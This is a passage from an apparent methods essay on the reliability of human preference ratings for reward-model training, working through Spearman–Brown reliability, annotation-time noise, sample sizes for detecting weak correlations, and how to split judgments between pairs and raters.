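*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports measured reliability for another kind of judgment, in which three raters scored the outputs of eight systems on 290 items. Reliability was 0.116 for one rater and 0.282 for the average of all three, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, it would take 31 raters to reach 0.8. Reliability was low partly because the raters used different parts of the scale, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Adjusting for each rater's average would remove this source of disagreement.

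A few votes per pair measure which response people prefer more reliably than they measure how much people disagree. Suppose that on half of the pairs 90% of people prefer one response over the other, and on the other half opinion is evenly split. Four votes then have a reliability of 0.65 as a measure of which response people prefer. Whether those votes are unanimous has a reliability of only 0.30 as a measure of difficulty. A dataset can therefore have enough raters per pair to train a reward model but too few to identify the hard pairs reliably.

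Researchers using annotation time must also decide what counts as noise. They could standardize each rater's times, as Burleigh did, and correlate two raters' times on the same pairs. This would measure how consistently pairs are slow across raters. But if a rater reliably hesitates over a pair because of their own tastes, this method treats the hesitation as error. Separating these stable personal differences from random noise would require the same people to judge some pairs twice.

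Burleigh combined three time measurements for each decision, while Kaufmann and colleagues used one. If a single measurement has a reliability of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.43 for the average of three. That increase would raise the MultiPref correlation only from 0.08 to about 0.12. Most of the gap between 0.08 and 0.32 must then come from something else, such as the long responses in MultiPref or the greater role of taste.

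### How many pairs does it take?

Weak correlations also require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = (2.8 / atanh(r))² + 3

pairs, where atanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which is close to r when r is small.

| Correlation to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,140 |
| 0.08 | 1,220 |
| 0.16 | 300 |
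| 0.32 | 75 |

With 150 pairs, the number Chang and colleagues gave their human raters, a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.23 or more. It would miss a correlation of 0.16 half the time and one of 0.08 about five times in six, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that two signals are unrelated. MultiPref's 10,461 pairs are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.03, so the weak link between time and agreement there is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures assume that the pairs are independent observations. If a few people judge all the pairs, their habits affect many observations at once, and the study needs more pairs or, better, more people.

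Reducing noise also reduces the number of pairs needed. In the earlier example, with a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5 for agreement and 0.2 for a single rater's time, detecting the relationship takes about 310 pairs. Averaging the times of three raters raises the observed correlation to 0.23 and cuts the number to about 145. This requires no additional raters, because measuring agreement already takes several.

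A researcher with a fixed number of judgments has to choose between more pairs and more raters per pair. In the example where half the pairs are easy and half are evenly split, the reliability of unanimity as a measure of difficulty is 0.11 with two raters, 0.23 with three, 0.30 with four and 0.32 with five. The chance of detecting a correlation depends on the number of pairs multiplied by this reliability. With 1,200 judgments, that product is 68 for two raters per pair, 92 for three, 89 for four and 76 for five. Three or four raters per pair would therefore be best for comparing signals, although one rater per pair seems better for training a reward model.
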